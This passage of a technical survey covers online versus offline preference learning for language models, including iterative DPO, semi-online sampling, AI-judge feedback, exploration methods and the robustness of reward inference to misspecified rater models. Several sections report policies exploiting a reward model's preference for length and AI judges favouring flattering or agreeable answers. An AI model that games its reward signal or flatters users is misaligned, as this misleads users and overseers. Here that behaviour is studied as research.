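| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

With accurate labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO without any fresh samples, which is strong evidence that the reward model itself matters. Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, but it was nearly five points behind. When they used DPO's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model, the results were worse.

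Fresh samples can make the policy worse when the reward model is inaccurate. In one experiment, reversing 45% of the labels made the reward model much less accurate, and iterative DPO kept training the policy on the reward model's mistakes. The win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third. DP3O does better because an unsure reward model gives probabilities near 0.5, which barely change the policy, whereas iterative DPO turns the same uncertain judgements into definite winners and losers.

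Zhang and colleagues also trained an implicit reward and a separate reward model on randomly flipped labels, using the same network and optimiser. The implicit reward could memorise all the labels, while the separate reward model did no better than guessing. An implicit reward has far more ways to fit noise because it adds up log-ratios over every token. The result supports the idea that reward models tend to learn simpler explanations of the votes, and it is evidence that the equivalence theorem's assumption of matching classes fails in practice.

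### How fresh do the samples need to be?

Drawing new samples at every training step is slow, because training must wait for the model to finish writing. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a compromise called semi-online training. A separate copy of the model generates the responses, and the developer updates that copy only every $s$ steps. Setting $s = 1$ gives full current-policy sampling. If the copy is never updated, all the responses come from the model as it was before training.

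They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and separately on ordinary user requests, where an existing reward model scored the responses. For each prompt, DPO used a better and a worse response from the samples. They also ran GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO that compares each response's score with the average for its prompt. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test instruction following. GPT-4o was the judge for both, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

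| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, samples from the original model only | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, copy updated every 5 steps | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, copy updated every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

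On mathematics, samples up to 100 steps old worked as well as fresh ones. On user requests, updating the sampling policy every 5 steps was nearly as good as updating it every step, but updating it every 100 steps made training too unstable to use. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling is harmless. A developer can therefore generate responses in large parallel batches and keep most of the benefit of fresh samples, if the batches don't get too old.

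The large gap between the second row and the later ones doesn't measure what fresh samples add when human labels are fixed, because neither scorer was fitted to a set of comparisons that DPO also used. A program that checks new answers supplies new, correct information every time it runs, and the existing reward model brought in knowledge from other data. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw responses to user requests grow longer during training, a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model's preference for length.

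Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OffSeeker* that developers don't need online reinforcement learning even for research agents, which answer difficult questions through many rounds of web searches. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to be widest on long tasks like this. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 33,000 recorded searches, then trained it with DPO on 21,000 pairs. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of hard questions in Chinese, their model scored 26.6. WebSailor-32B, which is four times larger and was trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 25.5, but WebExplorer-8B, also trained with reinforcement learning, scored 31.8.

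These comparisons are between whole systems trained on different data, so they don't isolate the effect of sampling. OffSeeker's DPO pairs also came from its own fine-tuned model, and another language model scored them. It would fit in Lanchantin and colleagues' table with the policies trained on samples from the original model. The DPO stage improved scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points, so one batch of the model's own responses can be useful on long tasks.

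Zhou and colleagues' results table also includes two other agents before and after reinforcement learning, and the benefit varies widely between them. On BrowseComp-ZH, WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3 to 44.1, while DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1. Such agents usually search the live web during training, so unlike a policy trained against a frozen reward model, they can also gain from information that was not in any fixed dataset.

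## What is gained by collecting new labels during training?

The methods in the previous section score new responses using only old comparisons. If raters also judge the policy's latest responses, each batch of votes adds information about their preferences.

The new votes also cover the responses where the reward model's mistakes do most harm. In the earlier example, response C won its only comparison with B by luck. The trained policy returns C, so raters would see C again and soon vote it down.

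### Early evidence

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran three processes at the same time: the policy trained on the current reward model, people compared short clips of the policy's recent behaviour, and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to all the comparisons so far. To test whether it mattered when the comparisons were collected, they also ran a version that collected them all at the start. For this test, a program supplied the labels in both versions from the task's true reward, with 700 labels for each simulated robot and 5,500 for most Atari games.

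The version with only early labels did poorly. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips didn't represent, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. This is a harsh test, because the early clips came from an untrained agent, whereas a language model's reference policy already writes sensible text.

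Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried collecting new labels periodically while training a 52-billion-parameter language model. Their reward models had become unreliable at high scores, where data was scarce. They therefore trained the best policy they could, asked crowdworkers to compare its responses, added those comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and policy, and repeated the process.

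A controlled test compared two policies, each trained using about 44,000 comparisons. The first policy's comparisons all came from the original dataset. The second policy's came in equal parts from the original dataset, from responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and from policies that had already been through RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Dataset size can't explain this result, but the greater variety in the second policy's data might explain part of it.

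### Replacing the raters with a language model

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, collected new labels at every training step by using a language model as the judge. Each step has three parts:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. The judge sees the pair in both orders, and its average score decides the winner.
3. The policy takes one DPO step on that pair.

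The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 and the judge was the largest. Human raters compared responses from online DPO with those from ordinary DPO, which was trained on a fixed set of human labels. For summaries, online DPO won 64% of comparisons and lost 8%, with the rest tied. It also won clearly on helpfulness and harmlessness. Its responses were longer, which raters often like, but it scored higher even against responses of the same length.

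This comparison changes who supplies the labels as well as when they are collected. Gemini Pro rated online DPO's summary better than ordinary DPO's 82% of the time when the largest PaLM 2 supplied the new labels. The figure fell to 47% with a medium-sized labelling model and 36% with one the same size as the policy, so new labels from these weaker models were no better than the old human labels.

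Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the benefit of new labels. They ran online DPO, in which the policy trains on its own latest responses, but took the labels from a frozen reward model trained on the largest PaLM 2's preferences. This version won less than 30% of comparisons against the version labelled directly by PaLM 2. Some loss is likely whenever a reward model imitates a judge, but a gap this large suggests that the frozen model judged the policy's newer responses poorly.

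### Iterative preference learning

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the process a formal analysis. Their procedure, which Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) restate in *RLHF Workflow*, repeats four steps:

1. **Update.** Fit a main policy to all the comparisons so far, using DPO or a reward model and PPO.
2. **Choose a partner.** Pick a second policy whose responses differ from the main policy's in ways that the comparisons have rarely tested.
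3. **Sample.** Draw a batch of prompts and take one response to each from each policy.
4. **Label.** Ask which response is better and add the answers to the data.

The batches are large because updating a language model is expensive. Throughout, the KL penalty measures distance from the original reference policy.

The guarantee requires human preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It also requires an optimiser that nearly solves the KL-penalised problem in each round, and a partner policy that explores. In practice, Xiong and colleagues used variants of the main policy as the partner. Their iterative version of DPO beat ordinary DPO in language-model experiments.

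The guarantee in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) requires roughly as many rounds as there are features. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so it would need thousands of rounds, far more than anyone would run with human raters.

### Good responses that raters never see

New labels correct overestimated rewards more reliably than underestimated ones. If a bad response's reward is overestimated, the policy produces it and raters vote it down. But the policy avoids a good response whose reward is underestimated, so raters may not see it again. Suppose raters would choose response C over response B 90% of the time, but C happened to lose its only comparison. Later batches will consist mostly of responses A and B, so C could stay undervalued for a long time.

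Rare responses pose the same problem. Suppose one response has a reward 2 higher than all the others, but the reference policy produces it once in a million times. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy would produce it 99.8% of the time, but 10,000 comparisons between the reference policy's responses have a 2% chance of including it. Training can make this worse by narrowing the range of responses. Bai and colleagues partly addressed the problem by collecting comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once. Data from another source can also help. Zhao and colleagues point out that it can contain behaviour the model would not yet reliably produce.

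Optimistic methods deliberately look for such responses. They score a response by an upper confidence bound on its reward, whereas pessimistic methods use a lower bound. After C loses its only comparison with B, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its reward is 2.9 above B's reward. The bound for A, which has won 600 of 1,000 comparisons with B, is only 0.5 above. An optimistic learner therefore collects more votes on C, and drops it if it loses its first four comparisons. If C actually beats B 90% of the time, the chance that it loses all four is one in ten thousand.

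Optimism about uncertain responses makes sense when more labels are coming, because trying a bad response takes a few votes and those votes correct the error. If the labels are fixed, pessimism is safer, since the developer may otherwise release a policy that returns the bad response.

Nobody can calculate a confidence bound for every response a language model might write. Cen and colleagues (2025) avoid this with value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), which Chen and colleagues describe. VPO favours reward functions that fit the votes and would also allow a high score on the RLHF objective. The per-prompt constant is a difficulty here, because adding 10 to every reward would raise the achievable score by 10 without changing any vote. VPO therefore subtracts the average reward of a fixed policy. If that is the reference policy, the formula for the optimal policy $\pi$ gives

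$$\text{best achievable improvement} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

In the first section's example this is 0.33, the difference between the optimal policy's total of 1.03 and the reference policy's 0.70. The loss for online training is then

$$\text{DPO loss} + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

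where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. The extra term lowers the probability of familiar responses, so when several policies fit the votes about equally well, training moves towards one that tries something else. With fixed labels, VPO reverses the sign. The term then raises the probability of familiar responses, as supervised fine-tuning on them would.

Xie and colleagues (2024) make a similar change to DPO in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. They describe the result as the first practical online exploration method for RLHF that is proven to use data efficiently for general classes of policy. The proof covers problems where each action has a predictable effect, including ordinary text generation.

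These methods deliberately cause something like the likelihood displacement that made DPO produce harmful answers in the refusal experiment, but here raters see the new responses in the next round. The extra term doesn't specify which unfamiliar responses to try, and most are nonsense, so the quality of the responses tried depends heavily on how the network generalises.

The known guarantees are also loose. Chen and colleagues report that VPO's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. But if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound includes a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. Li and Yan (2025) avoid this exponential factor when the list of possible responses is short. Their method replaces the fixed policy with the current one and draws each pair from the two most recent policies.

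### How each round improves the next

Kim and colleagues show that new labels can help a lot even without deliberate exploration. They analyse the simplest online version of DPO. Each round samples a batch of response pairs from the current policy, collects labels for them, and fits a new policy to that batch alone, keeping the original reference policy.

Kim and colleagues assume that every policy under consideration has the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}$, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. For each combination of features, they divide how much it varies under the optimal policy by how much it varies under the sampling policy. They call the largest such ratio coverage, $C$. It matters because comparisons provide little information about a feature that hardly varies among the sampled responses. $C$ equals 1 when the two policies are the same, and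 in the worst case it grows as $e^{2r}$, where $r$ is the distance between their weights $\theta$.

After a round with $n$ comparisons, the new distance is at most about

$$r_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{\frac{A\, C(r_{\text{old}})}{n}}$$

where $A$ combines several constants, including the number of features. A better policy has better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and leads to a better policy again.

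For example, suppose the reference policy starts at a distance of 3, coverage is $e^{2r}$, and each batch contains $100A$ comparisons. Treating the bound as exact gives the following distances.

| Batches so far | Coverage when sampling the latest batch | Distance, new labels each round | Distance, same number of labels, all from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 56 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
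| 3 | 4.4 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Reaching 0.11 with labels from the reference policy alone would take about 315 batches. However, the first batch has to be large enough. With batches a quarter of the size, the bound after one round would be 4.0, which is larger than the starting distance, so the argument would not guarantee any progress.

In general, let $C$ be the coverage at the start, $R$ the largest possible starting distance and $\varepsilon$ the target distance. Kim and colleagues proved that in the worst case, any method restricted to labels on the reference policy's responses needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Online DPO needs about

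$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} + C \log \frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

up to further logarithmic factors. They call this an exponential separation, but the phrase applies only to the factor that multiplies $C$, which falls from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $\log(R/\varepsilon)$. Halving the error still takes about four times as many comparisons once $\varepsilon$ is small. If the reference policy already covers the optimal policy well, new labels bring little benefit.

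The proof assumes that the optimal policy is in the policy class, that it varies in every feature direction, and that rewards stay bounded as $R$ grows. It also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. If the labels come from a judge with different preferences, the policy converges to the judge's preferences.

The analysis also suggests when to collect labels. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how fast coverage improves, the best schedule uses large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and one large batch at the end for precision. Kim and colleagues also designed a sampler that needs only two rounds and doesn't depend on the starting coverage. It takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that spreads responses across the features. Computing that distribution requires solving a separate problem for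 every prompt, and their experiments don't include the sampler.

Some iterative methods replace the reference policy with the latest policy after each round. This calls for caution because, if every round reaches its optimum, $K$ rounds have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $K$. In the first section's example, three rounds at $\beta = 1$ would give C a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.53, and further rounds would bring it closer to 1.

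### Do the experiments match the theory?

Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model labelling new pairs in each of five rounds. This online policy kept improving, while one trained for five passes over the first round's pairs levelled off early and then got worse. They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on general requests. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds, compared with 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO.

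These results are consistent with the theory but don't test its main claim, which compares methods that use the same number of labels. In the summarisation experiment, the online policy received five times as many labels as the offline one. The older experiments by Christiano et al. and Bai et al. are better evidence on this point because they held the number of labels fixed.

Kim and colleagues also tested REBEL, a method that trains the policy to match differences in a reward model's scores and uses the latest policy as its reference. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A corrected version was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. They predicted this pattern, though the differences are only about a percentage point.

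### What new labels cost

Labels were cheap in the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Raters took three to five seconds per pair, and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Text takes longer to judge, and Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 comparisons to change their model's behaviour visibly. At one minute each, those comparisons would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

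People also can't keep pace with a training run, so developers collect human labels in rounds. Each round adds a delay for labelling and retraining, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow. The labels also become harder to learn from. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted 74% of choices between responses from their early models, but 67% of those between responses from their RLHF policies. When responses are closer in quality, it takes more votes to tell which is better. If the better response wins 55% of the time, this takes about four times as many votes as if it wins 60%.

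AI judges remove most of the expense and delay of collecting new labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that reward models trained on AI labels gave results comparable to those of reward models trained on human labels for summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers can also change what an AI judge rewards by editing its instructions. When Guo and colleagues instructed their judge to prefer "helpful and very short" responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, though human raters also gave the responses lower quality scores.

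An AI judge's preferences only partly match people's, and some of the apparent benefit of online AI feedback may come from the judge's superior ability. Sharma et al. (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, found that the gains from the reinforcement learning step came almost entirely from using a judge, such as GPT-4, that was stronger than the model that had written the fine-tuning data. Simple fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses did better than the existing AI-feedback pipelines. Online AI feedback may therefore help less when no stronger model is available.

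*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges agreed with people more often when the judges scored each response than when they chose between two.

One compromise is to use expensive judgements sparingly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training against a cheap AI judge that is guided by an expert's written comments on a limited number of responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the policy, which wrote plans for alignment experiments, and the cheap judge. The expert was also a model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the experiment measures how much training can gain from a stronger judge's limited feedback, but not how closely either judge agrees with people.

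## How rational must the raters be?

More labels bring the fitted reward closer to what people want only if the developer has a good model of how people choose. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality with coefficient $\kappa$, which for two responses is the Bradley–Terry model. Real raters get tired and skim long answers, so the model is wrong to some degree. How much this distorts the fitted reward depends mostly on the kind of mistake raters make.

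### What the model assumes

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the Bradley–Terry model from assumptions about individual raters in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that every response has one true reward, and that each rater misjudges it by some amount, then picks whichever response looks better to them. If the difference between a rater's two misjudgements follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails, the share of raters who prefer $y_1$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$.

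On this account, raters don't choose at random, so a rater who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer. A hundred votes from one rater on one pair therefore give no more information than one vote, but the likelihood that developers maximise treats them as independent. Sun and colleagues note that the same formula also follows if the randomness arises when a rater makes a choice, in which case asking the same rater again would help.

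The logistic curve is itself an assumption. A model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 assumes instead that misjudgements follow a normal distribution. If we scale Thurstone's model to match the logistic model at a reward gap of 1, both predict that 73% of votes go to the better response. At a gap of 2 they still nearly agree, with 88% under the logistic model and 89% under Thurstone's. At a gap of 4, raters pick the worse response 1.8% of the time under the logistic model and 0.7% under Thurstone's. An analyst who used the logistic model on raters who follow Thurstone's model would mistake this gap of 4 for a gap of 5. Telling the two models apart would take hundreds of votes on pairs with the same large gap.

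The model also assumes one $\kappa$ for every rater, prompt and pair, so equal reward gaps produce equal error rates. This assumption fails predictably when responses resemble each other.

### Luce's axiom and near-duplicates

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property of Luce's choice model introduced earlier, follows directly from the Boltzmann formula. For any set of options $S$ that contains $y_1$ and $y_2$,

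$$\frac{P(y_1 \mid S)}{P(y_2 \mid S)} = \frac{e^{\kappa r(y_1)} \big/ \sum_{y \in S} e^{\kappa r(y)}}{e^{\kappa r(y_2)} \big/ \sum_{y \in S} e^{\kappa r(y)}} = e^{\kappa (r(y_1) - r(y_2))}$$

The sums cancel, so the odds between two options depend only on their own rewards.

Near-duplicates break this rule. Suppose raters split evenly between a joke and a poem, and we add a second copy of the poem with one comma moved. The formula gives each option a third of the votes, so a poem wins two thirds of the time. But people who preferred the joke have no reason to change their minds. The joke should keep its half, and the two poems should get about a quarter each. This changes the odds between the joke and the original poem from 1:1 to 2:1.

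The same problem distorts rewards inferred from demonstrations. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has a single natural phrasing and the other has 100. If writers choose the content first and give each answer half the time, the single phrasing appears in 50% of demonstrations and each of the 100 phrasings appears in 0.5%. An analyst who treats every phrasing as a separate option, with $\kappa = 1$, will conclude that the answer with a single phrasing has a reward higher by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$.

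The axiom constrains the votes even when raters compare only two options at a time, because odds must multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose a second version of the poem corrects a spelling mistake, and 95% of raters prefer it to the first. Since raters split evenly between the joke and the first version, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the corrected poem beats the joke 95% of the time. But correcting one spelling mistake would hardly affect anyone's choice between a joke and a poem.

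The derivation by Sun and colleagues allows a rater's misjudgements of the two responses to be independent. But someone who overrates one version of a poem will overrate the other by about the same amount, so the errors cancel and a tiny difference decides the rater's choice. $\kappa$ is therefore effectively higher for similar responses. Two responses sampled from the same policy are often similar, so a reward model may exaggerate the value of small edits compared with differences in substance.

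### Random error and systematic bias

If a short answer has a reward 0.5 higher than a long one, Boltzmann-rational raters with $\kappa = 1$ choose it 62% of the time. The majority of 11 raters prefers it 80% of the time, and the majority of 101 prefers it 99% of the time.

Now suppose raters unintentionally add 1 point for length. The long answer then looks 0.5 points better and gets 62% of the votes. A majority vote of 11 raters is now wrong 80% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong 99% of the time. Collecting more votes reduces random error, but it also makes the developer more certain of a biased conclusion.

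Measuring such a bias is difficult because longer answers are often better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model rewrite each response to exaggerate one feature, such as length or list formatting, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites separates the effect of the feature from the side effects of rewriting. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote decided which response they preferred. Four reward models and three AI judges scored the same kinds of pair.

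The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time. People often preferred lists too, and the reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For vague answers and unnecessary jargon, the reward models differed from the majority more than half the time. The AI judges chose flattering or overly agreeable answers in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose them in about 50%. With 100 pairs per feature, the human figures could be off by around 10 percentage points, but the largest differences are much larger than that.

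Reward models therefore have some biases that raters don't share, at least when other features stay the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 human comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Lists may have been more common in good answers, but a reward model can learn to reward the list itself.

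Policy training can greatly magnify such a preference. If a reward model scored responses only on whether they contained a list, a 65.5% win rate for lists would correspond to a reward gap of 0.64. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of using a list by $e^{6.4}$, or about 600.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where the user had suggested a right or wrong answer. All five showed a statistically significant bias towards agreeing with the user, though the four newer models did much better than the oldest.

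Correcting one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the responses, but the model also became overconfident and gave fewer correct answers on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Short answers leave less room for caveats, so the overconfidence isn't good evidence that raters like confidence.

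Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. The developer has to examine what the trained policy writes and track several features at once. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to establish success.

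### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

Calling a preference for length a bias assumes that people don't really want length. Suppose one response is better than another by $q$ and longer by $\ell$, and raters vote for it with probability $\sigma(q + \ell)$. Raters would vote this way if they valued both quality and length and made only random errors, or if they valued only quality but overrated long answers. Because both explanations predict the same votes, a developer who subtracts length from the reward relies on a judgement that doesn't come from the votes.

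Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ and environment perfectly looks for pairs $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

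They prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. They assume deterministic policies and bounded rewards, but the argument doesn't depend on either assumption.

The obvious reply is that we should prefer simple explanations, and that a planner built to ignore its input is contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function. They then give three absurd explanations of any behaviour:

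- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the opposite of what they want.

Each of these explanations takes little more code than a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward function has to reproduce the behaviour. These explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

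A related result is that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function barely changes the length of the program. In the Boltzmann model, for example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with $\kappa = 1$ predict the same votes as rewards of 0, −1 and −2 with $\kappa = -1$. Developers are surely right to assume that $\kappa$ is positive, but they could not establish this from any number of votes.

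Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable explanation would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They state this argument as an informal conjecture. It is plausible, but the sign-reversal result is a serious problem even if the conjecture is false.

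Asking people which of their choices were mistakes doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

They still hope that a few "normative assumptions", about what people want or what counts as roughly rational, would let the data determine the rest. People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share such assumptions. The edited pairs in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that even a modest assumption can be useful. If we assume that nobody wants padding that adds no information, votes for padded answers become evidence of error. Nobody has shown that a short list of such assumptions would be enough for human preferences in general.

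### Which wrong models are harmless?

RLHF makes strong assumptions about raters, so the practical question is how wrong those assumptions can be. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various irrationalities and inferred their rewards from their behaviour. The inferences were far less accurate when the analyst wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when the analyst modelled the irrationalities correctly. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

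Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which wrong models of a person's behaviour an analyst can assume without harm, given unlimited demonstrations in an environment with finitely many states and actions. The model the person actually follows must not produce any policy that the assumed model rules out.

| Assumed model | Real behaviour that still gives the right optimal policies | Real behaviour that still gives the right ranking of all policies |
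|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality, with every optimal action taken | Only the assumed behaviour | None, even if the assumption is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the most likely and every action is possible | Boltzmann rationality with any positive κ |
| Maximum causal entropy, a version of maximum-entropy IRL | No simple description | The same model with any weight on varied behaviour |

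The middle row is good news for a developer who wants only the best response. If a writer produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for reasons unrelated to the Boltzmann formula, the analyst infers a reward gap of 0.41 between A and B and 0.51 between B and C. These gaps may be the wrong size, but the analyst still ranks C highest.

Ranking all policies is much harder, because the person must follow the Boltzmann model with the same $\kappa$ in every state. Suppose one policy improves the answer to an easy prompt by 1, and another improves the answer to a hard prompt by 1.5. If $\kappa$ is 2 on the easy prompt and 0.5 on the hard one, the fitted improvements are 2 and 0.75, so the worse policy ranks higher.

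Skalse and Abate also proved that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the effects of actions. They required the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal policies, but expected small mistakes to cause only small errors.

### Can a small mistake cause a large error?

Two years later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured the size of the error and found that this expectation was wrong. It used a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping, scale and other changes that do not affect the ranking of policies. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways.

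They proved that if a model's predicted behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as in the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can produce a distance arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem assumes that the possible rewards include every reward function of some fixed size.

Near-ties explain the result. A response whose reward is 0.01 higher than the alternative's gets 50.25% of the votes, and one whose reward is 0.01 lower gets 49.75%. A shift of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference, and because the distance ignores scale, this counts as a complete error. In RLHF a fitted gap of 0.01 barely changes the policy at ordinary values of $\beta$, so the mistake often does little harm. It could still matter if the votes were close only because raters found an important question hard.

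The theorem about discount factors is more surprising. If the discount factor the analyst assumes differs at all from the person's real one, the inferred reward can be at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. This holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next, and for every model whose predictions don't change under reward shaping.

The error comes from shaping with very large potentials. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.99 but the true one is 0.98, shaping that is undetectable at 0.99 leaves an extra reward of $(0.99 - 0.98)\,\Phi(s')$ whenever the person enters state $s'$. With a potential of 1,000, that is 10 points per visit. A third theorem gives the same result for small mistakes about outcome probabilities. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid both problems, if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

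In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion, but they began with a negative theorem about continuous actions, such as the force on a joystick. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible real demonstrator whose KL divergence from the model is arbitrarily small in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half the largest possible. Every action in the dataset is also this demonstrator's single most likely action in that state.

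The proof constructs a demonstrator who follows the assumed model except for very narrow spikes of probability at the actions in the dataset. The spikes contain almost no total probability, so the divergence stays small, but they mislead the analyst completely. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unrealistic. The construction also does not work for pairwise votes, which offer only two actions. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.0002 can change a vote share by at most one percentage point.

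Their positive theorem makes two assumptions. Exactly one set of reward weights must fit the true model best, and both the true and the assumed log-probabilities of every action must be strongly concave in the weights. This means that they curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c > 0$. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true behaviour} \,\|\, \text{assumed behaviour})\big]$$

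averaged over the states that the person visits. A better model of people therefore guarantees a smaller limit on the error.

The earlier example of length bias shows the limits of such a guarantee. The true reward gap was 0.5 in favour of the short answer, but the analyst inferred 0.5 in favour of the long one, so the squared error is 1. The KL divergence between the real and assumed vote probabilities is 0.12. If the permitted gaps run from −1 to 1, $c$ is 0.105 and the bound is 2.3. The error is within the bound, but the analyst still prefers the wrong answer. The bound also becomes very loose when large gaps are possible. At a gap of 10, the logistic model's curvature is about 0.000045, which makes $2/c$ about 44,000.

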